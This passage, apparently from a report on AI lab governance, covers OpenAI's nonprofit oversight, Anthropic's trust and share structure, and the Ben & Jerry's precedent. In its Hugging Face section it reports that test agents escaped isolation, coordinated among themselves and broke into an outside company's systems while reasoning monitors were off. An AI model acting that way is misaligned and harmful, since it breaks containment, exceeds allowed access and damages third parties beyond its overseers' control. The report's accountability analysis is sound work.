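The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee reviews these decisions and can overrule them. It can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model has passed the company's own risk tests. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings. But the company's managers decide what to build and prepare most of the information the committee sees.

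Kolter testified at the Musk trial that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had delayed models many other times. He said nobody had resisted. His testimony, which Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes, is the best public evidence that nonprofit control has changed what OpenAI does. The size of the change is hard to judge because he did not explain which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or what the committee was worried about. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked them to give up much.

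### The same people on both boards

When the restructuring took effect, the Foundation had eight directors, and all except Kolter were also directors of the company. OpenAI said this would avoid "fragmented governance" and help the mission and the business advance together. The overlap makes it easier for the two boards to coordinate. But it also means that if the Foundation's directors used their power to dismiss the company's directors, they would mostly be removing themselves from the company's board.

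The memorandum required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano to the Foundation's board and its safety committee. Christiano had helped develop the technique of training models on human ratings while he worked at OpenAI. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began.

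Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but stressed that these were rough personal estimates. He also asked the world to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders could verify.

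Christiano's appointment gives the committee a leading safety researcher who has openly criticised the industry. But he joined as an additional director and did not replace anyone on the company's board. OpenAI had also added two bank executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards in July. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors therefore sit on both boards, compared with seven of eight a year earlier.

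Some directors have other business ties to OpenAI. *Not For Private Gain* points out that Vélez and Vince both run companies that are significant customers. Taylor chairs both boards and runs Sierra, which *OpenAI Report Card* lists as an OpenAI partner. The memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies.

Selling shares to the public could put more pressure on these directors. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for a public offering in June 2026. The Foundation would keep control after a listing as long as it kept its Class N shares. Its board could give them up, though, and most of the people voting would also be directors of the company. The Foundation would have to tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before it agreed to any change that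 removed its right to appoint directors. He would have no automatic veto, but the notice would give him time to go to court.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Not For Private Gain reviewed the published evidence that September. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 of them took part in the attack. They appear to have been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

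OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. In May, one of its teams noticed agents from separate experiments communicating, but did not understand why this mattered. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the tests and advised that stopping them "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI fixed it and resumed testing three days later. Its systems for monitoring the agents' reasoning were not running on these tests. It reportedly took OpenAI a week to realise that its own agents had carried out the attack.

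The committee's power to halt a release would not have helped, because these models were still in testing. Its authority also covers the company's safety practices during development, so it could have demanded better monitoring if it had known about the problem. OpenAI has not said publicly what the committee knew before the attack, but it did say that the committee would oversee the investigation.

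Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee could have kept up anyway. Its members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that they had their own staff to help oversee the company. At the trial, Taylor described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That fairly describes who does the daily work, but it leaves out the oversight that the nonprofit had promised the attorneys general.

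The coalition also assessed each of 20 commitments in the agreements. It judged OpenAI compliant on five and presumed it was complying with eight more, often because nothing public suggested otherwise. It rated three as potentially noncompliant: the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions, the duty to give the nonprofit enough resources, and the independence of the company's board. The remaining four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. The raters were campaigners who opposed the restructuring, but they gave OpenAI credit where they found evidence of compliance.

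Another complaint concerns the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had promised to update before any model reached the "critical" level of danger. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached that level in cybersecurity. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had not yet updated the framework to set out the necessary safeguards. OpenAI had also published a weaker set of rules in May to comply with Californian and European law. Breaking those rules could lead to penalties under the Californian law, while the stronger promises in the older framework are voluntary.

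OpenAI responded to the attack by pausing some training and testing, and in August it promised new safeguards and an updated framework. It also published a technical report and let METR and Redwood Research investigate the agents' behaviour. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) adds that OpenAI was creating more isolated testing environments and tightening the limits on internet access. These changes are sensible, but most came after Hugging Face, an outside company, had discovered the problem.

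### What has the Foundation spent?

The restructuring gave the Foundation shares worth about $130 billion in October 2025. By the following September, they were worth close to $200 billion. Taylor (2025) announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation would initially commit $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", or technical work to limit the risks of AI. He gave no timetable and did not say how much would go to each.

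Actual spending has been much smaller. A separate $50 million fund for community groups and other nonprofits awarded about $40 million at the end of 2025. In March 2026 the Foundation made its first full-time hires and said it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year. At $1 billion a year, spending the $25 billion would take 25 years.

Not For Private Gain calculates that $1 billion is less than 1% of the Foundation's wealth, while the law would require a private foundation to spend about 5%. On $200 billion, that would be $10 billion a year. The comparison is a little harsh, because the Foundation is new and most of its wealth is in shares that did not yet trade publicly. Giving away billions quickly without much waste is also hard. But Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have AGI internally by the end of 2026, and if the Foundation's directors believe him, they have little reason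 to save the money for later decades.

The resilience programme, led by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, is probably the most valuable part of the arrangement for basic safety research. Even a tenth of the $1 billion would be more than METR raised in the six months to August 2026. The programme could pay for public tests and other research that OpenAI would never profit from. But researchers who relied on it would be taking money from the owner of a frontier lab, something METR and Apollo Research both avoid.

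### Can anyone enforce the mission in court?

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust by turning OpenAI towards profit, and had enriched themselves. Donors usually can't sue a charity for neglecting its mission, so it was unusual for the case to reach a jury.

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, the jury deliberated for less than two hours and rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late. He had three years to sue, and the jury found that he had known about the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and said a "substantial amount of evidence" supported it (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

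The jury never decided whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust, so the verdict does not mean that OpenAI kept its promises. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that jurors also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped, or whether Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival should count against him. The case suggests that donors need to sue early. That is difficult when a nonprofit changes gradually, because each step may look harmless at the time.

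The attorneys general are in a stronger position. OpenAI's senior managers must be available to meet California Attorney General Bonta's office every quarter, and the Foundation must pay for any experts he needs to review major changes. He can also take disputes about the memorandum to court. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), released when the restructuring went ahead, described these terms as concessions to ensure that OpenAI would prioritise safety.

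On 16 November 2026 California Attorney General Bonta sued the Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models without proper safeguards though it knew they were dangerous, and that it misled the public about this. He wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, impose penalties and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua.

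Bonta based the suit on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which he could also use against a lab that no nonprofit controls. The court may therefore never decide whether OpenAI's directors put the mission first. Bonta also complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If that is true, the regular meetings in the memorandum have not given him the information he needs.

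OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He also said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand what went wrong (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other labs have had similar accidents, though Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's the most serious.

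The complaint quotes a warning about a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" to show how urgent the danger is, and attributes it to current and former OpenAI employees. The words are from the statement Christiano published when he joined the Foundation's board.

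## Who controls Anthropic now that it is a listed company?

Anthropic's seven co-founders and an independent body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust together control the company. The Trust can elect four of the seven directors. The founders can elect the other three and win almost any other shareholder vote. People who have bought shares since trading began on 19 November 2026 have very little say. But the Trust could lose its majority, because a committee of the board can ask Anthropic's employees to decide who fills one of the Trust's four seats.

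### How the Trust works

Anthropic announced the Trust, a purpose trust, in September 2023, two months before the crisis at OpenAI. According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees must ensure that the company pursues both its mission and profit, so a trustee who ignored profit altogether would be misusing the role.

The trust is designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. Citing the final prospectus, Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the trustees choose their successors by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating committee. They serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The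 fifth position was vacant when Anthropic filed the prospectus.

The Trust's main power is its right to elect directors. Under the 2023 plan, the number of seats it could fill would grow in steps as time passed and Anthropic raised more money, reaching a majority of the board within four years. The Trust has been entitled to four of the seven seats since February 2026, but it has rarely filled all four. It appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, in April, and Jay Kreps resigned from another of its seats in May. That seat was still empty in late October, so the Trust's directors seem to have formed a majority for only a few weeks before the offering.

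The trustees have no authority over Anthropic's daily management or strategy, according to the company's registration statement (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes the Trust as able to block important decisions, but the Trust would apparently have to do this through its directors. The charter that applied before the offering, which the pseudonymous writer loops examined in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), required Anthropic to notify the Trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. Notice gives the trustees time to act but doesn't itself let them block the step.

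Only the company and its large, long-standing shareholders can enforce the Trust's terms, and those shareholders are more likely to sue because the trustees were too cautious than because they were too lax.

### What each class of share can do

Anthropic now has five classes of common stock. In the table, "general vote" means a vote on any matter open to shareholders as a whole.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits? | Voting power |
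|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | Yes | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires it |
| T | The Trust, which has a single share | No | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders, which has a single share | No | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors |
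| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Votes only on certain limited matters |

The F share gives the founders far more votes than their financial stake would. Lichtenberg reports that each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, or 1.68 billion in total. He puts another block of 846.8 million shares at about 5% of the company, which implies that there are about 16.9 billion shares overall. The founders therefore own roughly a tenth of Anthropic but have more than half of the general vote, and issuing more stock can't dilute the F share.

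The founders can use this power only if most of them agree on how to vote. Otherwise, the F share's votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if Class A holders voted 70% to 30% for a proposal, the F share's votes would divide the same way and the proposal would pass. The F share disappears once their holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

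Outside investors would then gain some influence but still wouldn't control the company. The Trust's share has no expiry date. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, adds that the board would then split into three groups of similar size with staggered three-year terms. Companies once commonly used this arrangement to discourage hostile takeovers, because it prevents shareholders from replacing the whole board at once.

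The F share already protects Anthropic from the sort of takeover Hart and Zingales described. A bidder who bought every Class A share would have only 49.9% of the general vote and no say over the Trust's seats. Small shareholders could still sell to a bidder who wanted to drop safety tests, but their sales wouldn't give the bidder control.

Investors had more formal power before the offering. The holders of voting preferred shares, a class that start-ups typically sell to venture capital funds, elected one director, Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital. The general vote now fills all three seats that the Trust doesn't fill, so the founders can choose those directors.

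Some of the largest investors, including Amazon and Google, have no general votes because they hold Class N shares. Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the offering and Google owned 13.4%, before a small dilution from extra shares. Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC took part in a $26 billion private sale of Class N shares alongside the offering. Five of these seven companies supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners.

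Suppliers may have influence as superstakeholders, even without votes. Their contracts cover when Anthropic can draw on promised financing, which delivery milestones release money, and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner cautions that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

### The vote employees may get

One of the Trust's four directors is called the designated director. The board's nominating committee can reject the trustees' choice for this seat and refer the decision to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage. The committee can do the same if the trustees try to remove the designated director without cause, meaning without alleging misconduct.

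This check is narrow but important, because the trustees can freely fill only three seats, the same number as the founders. To have a majority, they need the committee or the employees to accept their choice for the fourth.

The committee, which can challenge the Trust's choices, includes Daniela Amodei, a co-founder who is also the company's president and board chair. Nasdaq normally requires an independent nominating committee but exempts "controlled companies". Anthropic qualifies because the Trust can elect most of its directors, and the exemption allows Amodei to sit on the committee.

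Employees are worth consulting because they know the technology well and their vote could prevent a handful of trustees from installing an unsuitable majority. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the planned employee shares as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. But many employees presumably own ordinary stock too, so a delay that protected the public could cost them a lot of money. They might still support the trustees if they thought a model was dangerous, and they would be better placed than most people to know whether it was.

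### A dispute over a profitable model

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that would earn billions of dollars. The trustees think it is too dangerous to release and want a chief executive who will delay it. The founders, including the current chief executive, Dario Amodei, want to release it now.

The trustees can't dismiss him themselves. If they decide by majority, three of the four must agree, and they must then persuade the directors they elected. Those directors have their own fiduciary duties and may disagree.

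Under the default rules in section 141(b) of the Delaware Code, a board meeting is valid only if directors holding a majority of the board's seats attend, and a motion passes only if a majority of those present vote for it. Anthropic therefore needs at least four directors at a meeting. The table assumes that these rules apply, though a company can change them to some extent. Except where stated, it also assumes that the Trust's directors want to replace Amodei and the other three don't.

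| Situation | Votes to replace him | Votes to keep him | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven seats are filled and everyone votes | 4 | 3 | The board replaces him |
| All seven are filled, but one of the Trust's directors sides with the founders | 3 | 4 | He stays |
| One Trust seat is empty and everyone votes | 3 | 3 | He stays, because a tied motion fails |
| One Trust seat is empty, and he attends without voting | 3 | 2 | He stays, because three is not a majority of the six present |
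| One Trust seat is empty, and he leaves the meeting | 3 | 2 | The board replaces him, because three is a majority of the five present |
| One Trust seat is empty, and the founders' three directors stay away | 3 | 0 | He stays, because too few directors are present |

A single vacancy among the Trust's four directors can therefore protect the chief executive from dismissal. All four could meet and dismiss him even if the other three board members refused to attend, but three Trust directors would need at least one of those others to attend.

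An empty seat could cause an even bigger problem if the board voted on the model instead of on Amodei's job. The charter that applied before the offering let the chief executive break a tie if they were a director with no conflict of interest. Amodei would presumably have a conflict in a vote on his own dismissal, but he might not in a vote on whether to delay a model, in which case he could turn a 3–3 tie into a decision to release it. It isn't clear whether the new charter Anthropic adopted for the offering kept this rule.

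The trustees' obvious response would be to fill the empty seat. If it was one of their three ordinary seats, they could appoint someone who shared their concerns. If it was the designated seat, the committee could send the trustees' candidate to an employee vote, and the trustees would have to win over the staff as the planned release approached. They would face the same obstacle if they wanted to replace a designated director who sided with the founders. It is unclear what would happen if the employees rejected the candidate. If the seat stayed empty, the board would remain split 3–3.

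The decision to release a powerful but dangerous model might not reach Anthropic's board. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, found that the prospectus did not make it immediately clear who has the final say. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen an explicit rule leaving such decisions to the board. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, thinks the filing does show who can pause a release, but advises investors to test whether that authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target.

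The board has a safety and risk committee made up of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both appear to hold Trust seats. If they learned about the danger early enough, they could raise it with the other directors before the release. The trustees' influence would then depend mostly on whether they had chosen good directors months or years earlier.

Even a 4–3 vote might not end the dispute. Anthropic's founders could threaten to leave, as most of OpenAI's staff did in 2023, and any researchers who followed them might build a comparable model elsewhere.

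### Can shareholders still switch the Trust off?

The kill switch in the 2023 design let a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to rise as the Trust gained board seats, but Anthropic didn't publish the percentages. AI Lab Watch, a blog that scrutinises AI companies, complained that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the Trust could act against shareholders' wishes.

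loops found no such switch in the September 2026 charter. That charter did have a way to convert the Trust's share into ordinary stock, but this required the Trust's own consent as well as supermajorities of several classes of shareholder. Any power to remove the Trust against its will would therefore have to be in the trust agreement, which was still private in early October. A separate voting agreement, also private, might have limited how the Trust could choose directors.

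Later accounts differ. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. This could refer to the check on the designated director or to some wider power. Stokel-Walker describes the structure as very hard to change because several parties would have to agree. Anthropic has also planned for what happens if the Trust's share ceases to exist or passes to someone who isn't bound by the mission. Directors would still have to follow the charter's public-benefit provisions. Anthropic told investors that it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

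None of this establishes whether outside investors can still disable the Trust, or how large a majority they would need. It would be rash to rely on the Trust on the assumption that they no longer can.

The F share would change how any surviving switch worked. Suppose ending the Trust required *S* percent of the general vote. Outside investors could never reach a majority alone, because all the Class A shares together have only 49.9% of the vote. With the founders' support, the fraction of Class A votes they needed would be

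(*S* − 50.1) / 49.9.

The founders would need about half of the Class A votes to end the Trust if *S* were 75, and about 70% if it were 85. In either case, they could veto any attempt by other shareholders to end it. The results would be different if the trust agreement counted shares instead of votes, or required each class to approve separately.

### Balanced experiment or founder control?

Anthropic argues that no single group should be able to decide everything. Investors provide capital without gaining control, and trustees with no financial stake choose most of the directors. The founders keep a majority of the general vote because, in Anthropic's words, they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Trust provides some protection if the founders' judgment gets worse, and the employee vote provides some if the trustees' judgment does. Anthropic has also described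 the Trust as an experiment, which is a fair reason to keep a way to correct it.

This argument is strongest when the pressure comes from outside investors. They can't elect a director against the founders' wishes, and a bidder can't buy control on the stock market. If the founders and trustees both want to delay a model, shareholders who object can do little except sell their shares or sue.

Critics are more worried about a dispute inside the company. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic largely as they like as long as they keep the F share. The Trust would become the dominant body only after enough of them had left. That may be many years away, and the most important decisions about AI may come much sooner.

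Mowshowitz also thinks the trustees look like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. None of the current four is mainly known for AI safety research, which supports this view. However, Anthropic listed AI safety first on the cover of its registration statement among the kinds of expertise it intended trustees to have. Bernanke and the others may be good at resisting commercial pressure, and they can take advice. But in a technical dispute, they might have to rely on explanations from the people whose decision they were questioning.

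The trustees' independence is another concern. Frazier called the selection of five people for such consequential decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He said the founders' part in choosing the first trustees might help to preserve the mission, but might also raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Because trustees choose their successors, the initial selection could affect the Trust long after the first trustees have left. The law professor Jesse Fried had the opposite worry about such bodies, telling Fortune that people who are hard to remove can do great damage to a business.

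The complaint about secrecy was justified until October, because Anthropic was asking the public to trust an arrangement whose full rules it hadn't published. The *Wall Street Journal* was still calling the Trust opaque days before the registration statement appeared. The filing disclosed much more about the share classes and how directors are appointed, but readers still need the terms for changing or ending the Trust to judge whether its power will last.

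The Trust seems powerful against investors acting alone but much weaker against founders and employees acting together. The offering increased both this strength and this weakness, because it gave the founders a majority of the general vote and the employees a formal role.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warned investors that Class A holders would generally be unable to affect the result of a shareholder vote or the election of directors. It stated on the cover of its registration statement that it has a duty to balance shareholders' returns against its mission. It also called its governance structure "novel".

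It is less clear how much profit Anthropic would give up. Mowshowitz thinks the company tried to sound as normal as possible and played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On his reading, it would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but would slow down AI development only if the rest of the industry did too. It also warned that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to speed up the development of better AI. Investors had little reason to expect Anthropic to make a large sacrifice alone.

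Anthropic's finances could make a delay affordable in the short run but expensive later. The Irish Times expected the company to burn billions of dollars in its first years as a public company. Mowshowitz is more optimistic, citing positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and about $131 billion on hand before the offering. The offering and the private sale raised about $117 billion after fees and expenses.

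However, Anthropic has roughly $900 billion of long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of this falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion at an annual rate. The offering's proceeds could cover that year's commitments about 1.7 times, so the company wouldn't run out of cash if it held back one model for a few months. But it needs to grow a lot to meet the full $900 billion, and repeated delays could put that growth at risk. Its obligations to suppliers might then be a bigger concern than pressure from shareholders.

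Before the shares went on sale, SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, published a letter urging caution about the offering. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic labeled ‘high risk’ as investors’ concerns rise pre-IPO*, reports that investors had identified environmental, social and governance risks in Anthropic's business model and finances. Their main complaint about control is that buyers of Class A shares bear losses if the founders or trustees make bad decisions, but can't replace them.

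Investors accepted these terms voluntarily, and many companies now offer similar ones. In 2025, 41% of companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies with several classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The most promising companies may be the ones that can get investors to accept weak voting rights, so these figures don't show that such rights improve performance. Also, most founders with extra votes don't share control with a mission guardian.

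Anthropic's offer price was $83 a share, and the stock closed at $88.91 on 20 November. Investors were evidently willing to pay for a claim on the profits with very little control. This is weaker evidence of how they would react if the company gave up a large profit for its mission.

### The Public Benefit Fund

In October 2026, Anthropic also announced a Public Benefit Fund with an initial 5% of the company's shares, subject to shareholders' approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The fund's 846.8 million Class N shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price.

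The board may, but doesn't have to, add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. It is unclear from the announcement whether each 50% is measured from the baseline or from the previous step. If Anthropic tripled in value from the baseline, the fund could hold up to 13% under the first reading (four additions) or up to 9% under the second (two additions).

Anthropic wholly owns the fund, which is a limited liability company rather than a charity. It chose this form so that it could switch between kinds of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. One possible use is to help workers whose jobs AI disrupts, a problem to which Anthropic had already committed $200 million.

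This flexibility makes the promise less binding. A charity would face the nondistribution constraint and supervision by an attorney general. The legal form of Anthropic's fund doesn't provide those safeguards, and the company still owns the shares until it gives them away. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, the fund also has no say in choosing the company's directors.

The fund may not do much for basic safety research either. Anthropic says it keeps its safety and interpretability work in-house because that work has commercial as well as public value. The fund would be a natural source of money for research with no commercial value to Anthropic, such as public tests that outsiders design and maintain. But Anthropic hasn't reserved any of the fund for such research, and some evaluators, such as METR, wouldn't accept the money.

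## Why do bodies meant to protect a mission succeed or fail?

Mission guardians tend to succeed when the mission costs investors little. The best-known failures came when guardians tried to impose a large cost without the support of the people who ran the company. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that guardians fail by doing too little, because superstakeholders (employees and suppliers with a large stake in future profits) can defeat them. Fried and Reiter (2026) argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* that guardians may also do too much. Because guardians answer to nobody, they may harm investors and their own mission at the same time.

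Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have ever let self-appointed guardians override profit-seeking investors for a mission that clashes sharply with profit: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Three cases are too few to establish a general rule, and the count depends on how sharp the clash must be for a company to qualify. It also leaves out successful companies whose controlling foundations want them to make money.

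### How employees and suppliers can defeat a guardian

Employees paid only a salary usually want a stable employer, and suppliers waiting for payment want a customer that will survive. Owning shares makes both keener on risky strategies that might bring huge returns. Start-ups still give out shares because they have little cash and banks are reluctant to lend to them.

Suppose a researcher's shares are worth $2 million under the present chief executive and $0.5 million under the replacement whom the guardians prefer. If the best offer elsewhere is worth $0.3 million more than the researcher's salary, a threat to resign is a bluff. If a large technology company offers $1.5 million, the threat is credible. The researcher would still rather stay and have the old chief executive back, so the threat is also useful. In general, let *k* be the value of the shares if the guardians get their way,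 *v* their value if the guardians back down, and *w* the outside offer. The researcher has a credible threat, and a reason to bargain with it, when

*k* < *w* < *v*.

OpenAI's employees were probably in this position in November 2023. Share sales valued the company at $29 billion in 2023 and $80 billion in early 2024. During the crisis, outside buyers were pulling out of a planned purchase of employees' shares and considering whether to value their holdings at zero. Microsoft raised *w* by offering the employees jobs. Altman had once said that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work.

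Protections against shareholders don't help here, because this power comes from being able to leave, not from votes. The chapter calls its account of the crisis partly speculative, but the incentives it describes were real.

### Ben & Jerry's: two decades of compromise

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and used it to promote causes such as sustainable farming. The company's share price halved between 1993 and 1999, which attracted buyers. Cohen and a group of investors offered $38 a share to take it private, but in April 2000 the board accepted $43.60 a share from Unilever, a consumer goods company. *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (van den Hoek, 2025) argues that this sale decided the company's fate, because founders who give up ownership lose their best means of protecting a mission.

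The merger agreement was meant to replace that protection. Unilever would appoint the chief executive and control finance and operations, while an independent board would look after the social mission and the brand's integrity. Unilever had two of the board's 11 seats. The other nine directors chose their own successors, and Unilever could not remove them. They could stop the chief executive from using the trademark in ways they reasonably considered inconsistent with the brand. Unilever also gave $5 million to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation and promised donations of $1.1 million a year for at least ten years.

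This worked fairly well for two decades. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The board says it objected because the closure would have devastated the local economy, and Unilever dropped the plan. The directors sometimes considered suing Unilever, but the two sides kept their disagreements private.

However, the agreement allowed the social mission to evolve consistently with its history and, as van den Hoek points out, gave the two sides no guidance on resolving conflicts over what that meant.

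### The 2021 decision on sales in Israel

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold the ice cream under licence since the late 1980s. He sold it in Israel and in territory that Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. In July 2020 the independent board told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements in that territory. But Israeli law forbids companies from discriminating between customers by location, so Zinger apparently couldn't stop selling in the settlements while still selling in Israel.

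On 19 July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, publicly objected that it had not approved this promise.

Fried and Reiter think the directors exceeded their authority. They argue that the historical mission concerned farming, ingredients and charity, and that the company's articles called it "nonpartisan". But the directors had a case too, because the mission was so broad that it could support either side. The mission statement that van den Hoek quotes also committed the company to opposing injustice internationally and supporting nonviolent ways of achieving peace.

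The decision was expensive for Unilever. At least six American states told their pension funds to sell its securities, and a New York fund alone held $111 million of its shares. Zinger and some of Unilever's investors sued. Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion in a short period, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth.

It is unclear how much of that loss the directors caused. Unilever also released disappointing financial results at about the same time, when rising commodity prices were reducing its expected profit margins. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) gives a larger loss of $20–26 billion over the following months, but more unrelated events could have contributed over that longer period. Unilever's chief executive announced his retirement in September 2022, after investors had criticised the company's overall performance.

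In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger, a licensee whose contract was about to end, by giving him the rights he needed to run the business himself, including the Hebrew trademarks. He could now sell the ice cream in Israel and the disputed territory for as long as he liked, an outcome the directors had helped to bring about even though they had wanted to end those sales.

They did win some concessions. Zinger did not get the English trademarks. After the board sued, Unilever agreed in December 2022 to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers and to give $5 million to human rights groups, which Mittal would choose with Unilever's consent. The two sides then disagreed about which groups to fund. In November 2024 the board sued again, claiming that Unilever had blocked donations and suppressed its public statements.

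Fried disclosed that he had served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration related to one of the disputes in the paper, possibly this one, but he did not name the dispute or the side that hired him. The paper also draws heavily on Unilever's court filings. The main events are a matter of public record, but the paper's judgments of the directors' motives warrant some caution.

### How the owner regained control

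Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. As the new parent took over, it limited independent directors to nine years of service, which removed Mittal and two colleagues. The remaining independent directors resigned because they refused to sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the two directors the parent company had appointed.

The former directors challenged these changes in court. On 21 August 2026 a federal judge dismissed major parts of their lawsuit (Stempel, 2026, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry’s lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*) but let some claims about payments and governance proceed (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*). Later that month the company added three independent directors with experience in areas such as civil rights and environmental justice (Mirza,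 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission*). Cohen said the dispute was about whether the company would "continue to take stands that not everybody agrees with" (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*).

Before the removals, Van den Hoek concluded that the independent board's control of its own seats was "surprisingly resilient" and protected the mission much better than contractual promises did. This now looks too optimistic, though the courts could still restore some of the board's power. The removals also raise doubts about Fried and Reiter's description of the directors as "fully insulated" from investors. Fried and Reiter reply that the legality of the removals is disputed, and that for more than four years everyone behaved as if nobody could remove the directors.

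Both explanations fit part of this story. Directors who had to answer to Unilever would probably not have announced the decision in 2021. But the directors could not carry it out, because Unilever controlled the staff and the money. Fried and Reiter suggest that the directors may have misjudged their power, or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding. Even the charitable foundation depends on the parent company. In July 2026 the foundation said its operations were at risk unless Magnum restored its funding, while Magnum said it remained committed to paying (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*).

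### Why foundation-owned companies have less trouble

Foundations and trusts control many companies without this sort of conflict:

| Company | Who controls it? | Does it have outside investors? | What does the controlling body or main owner do with its profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
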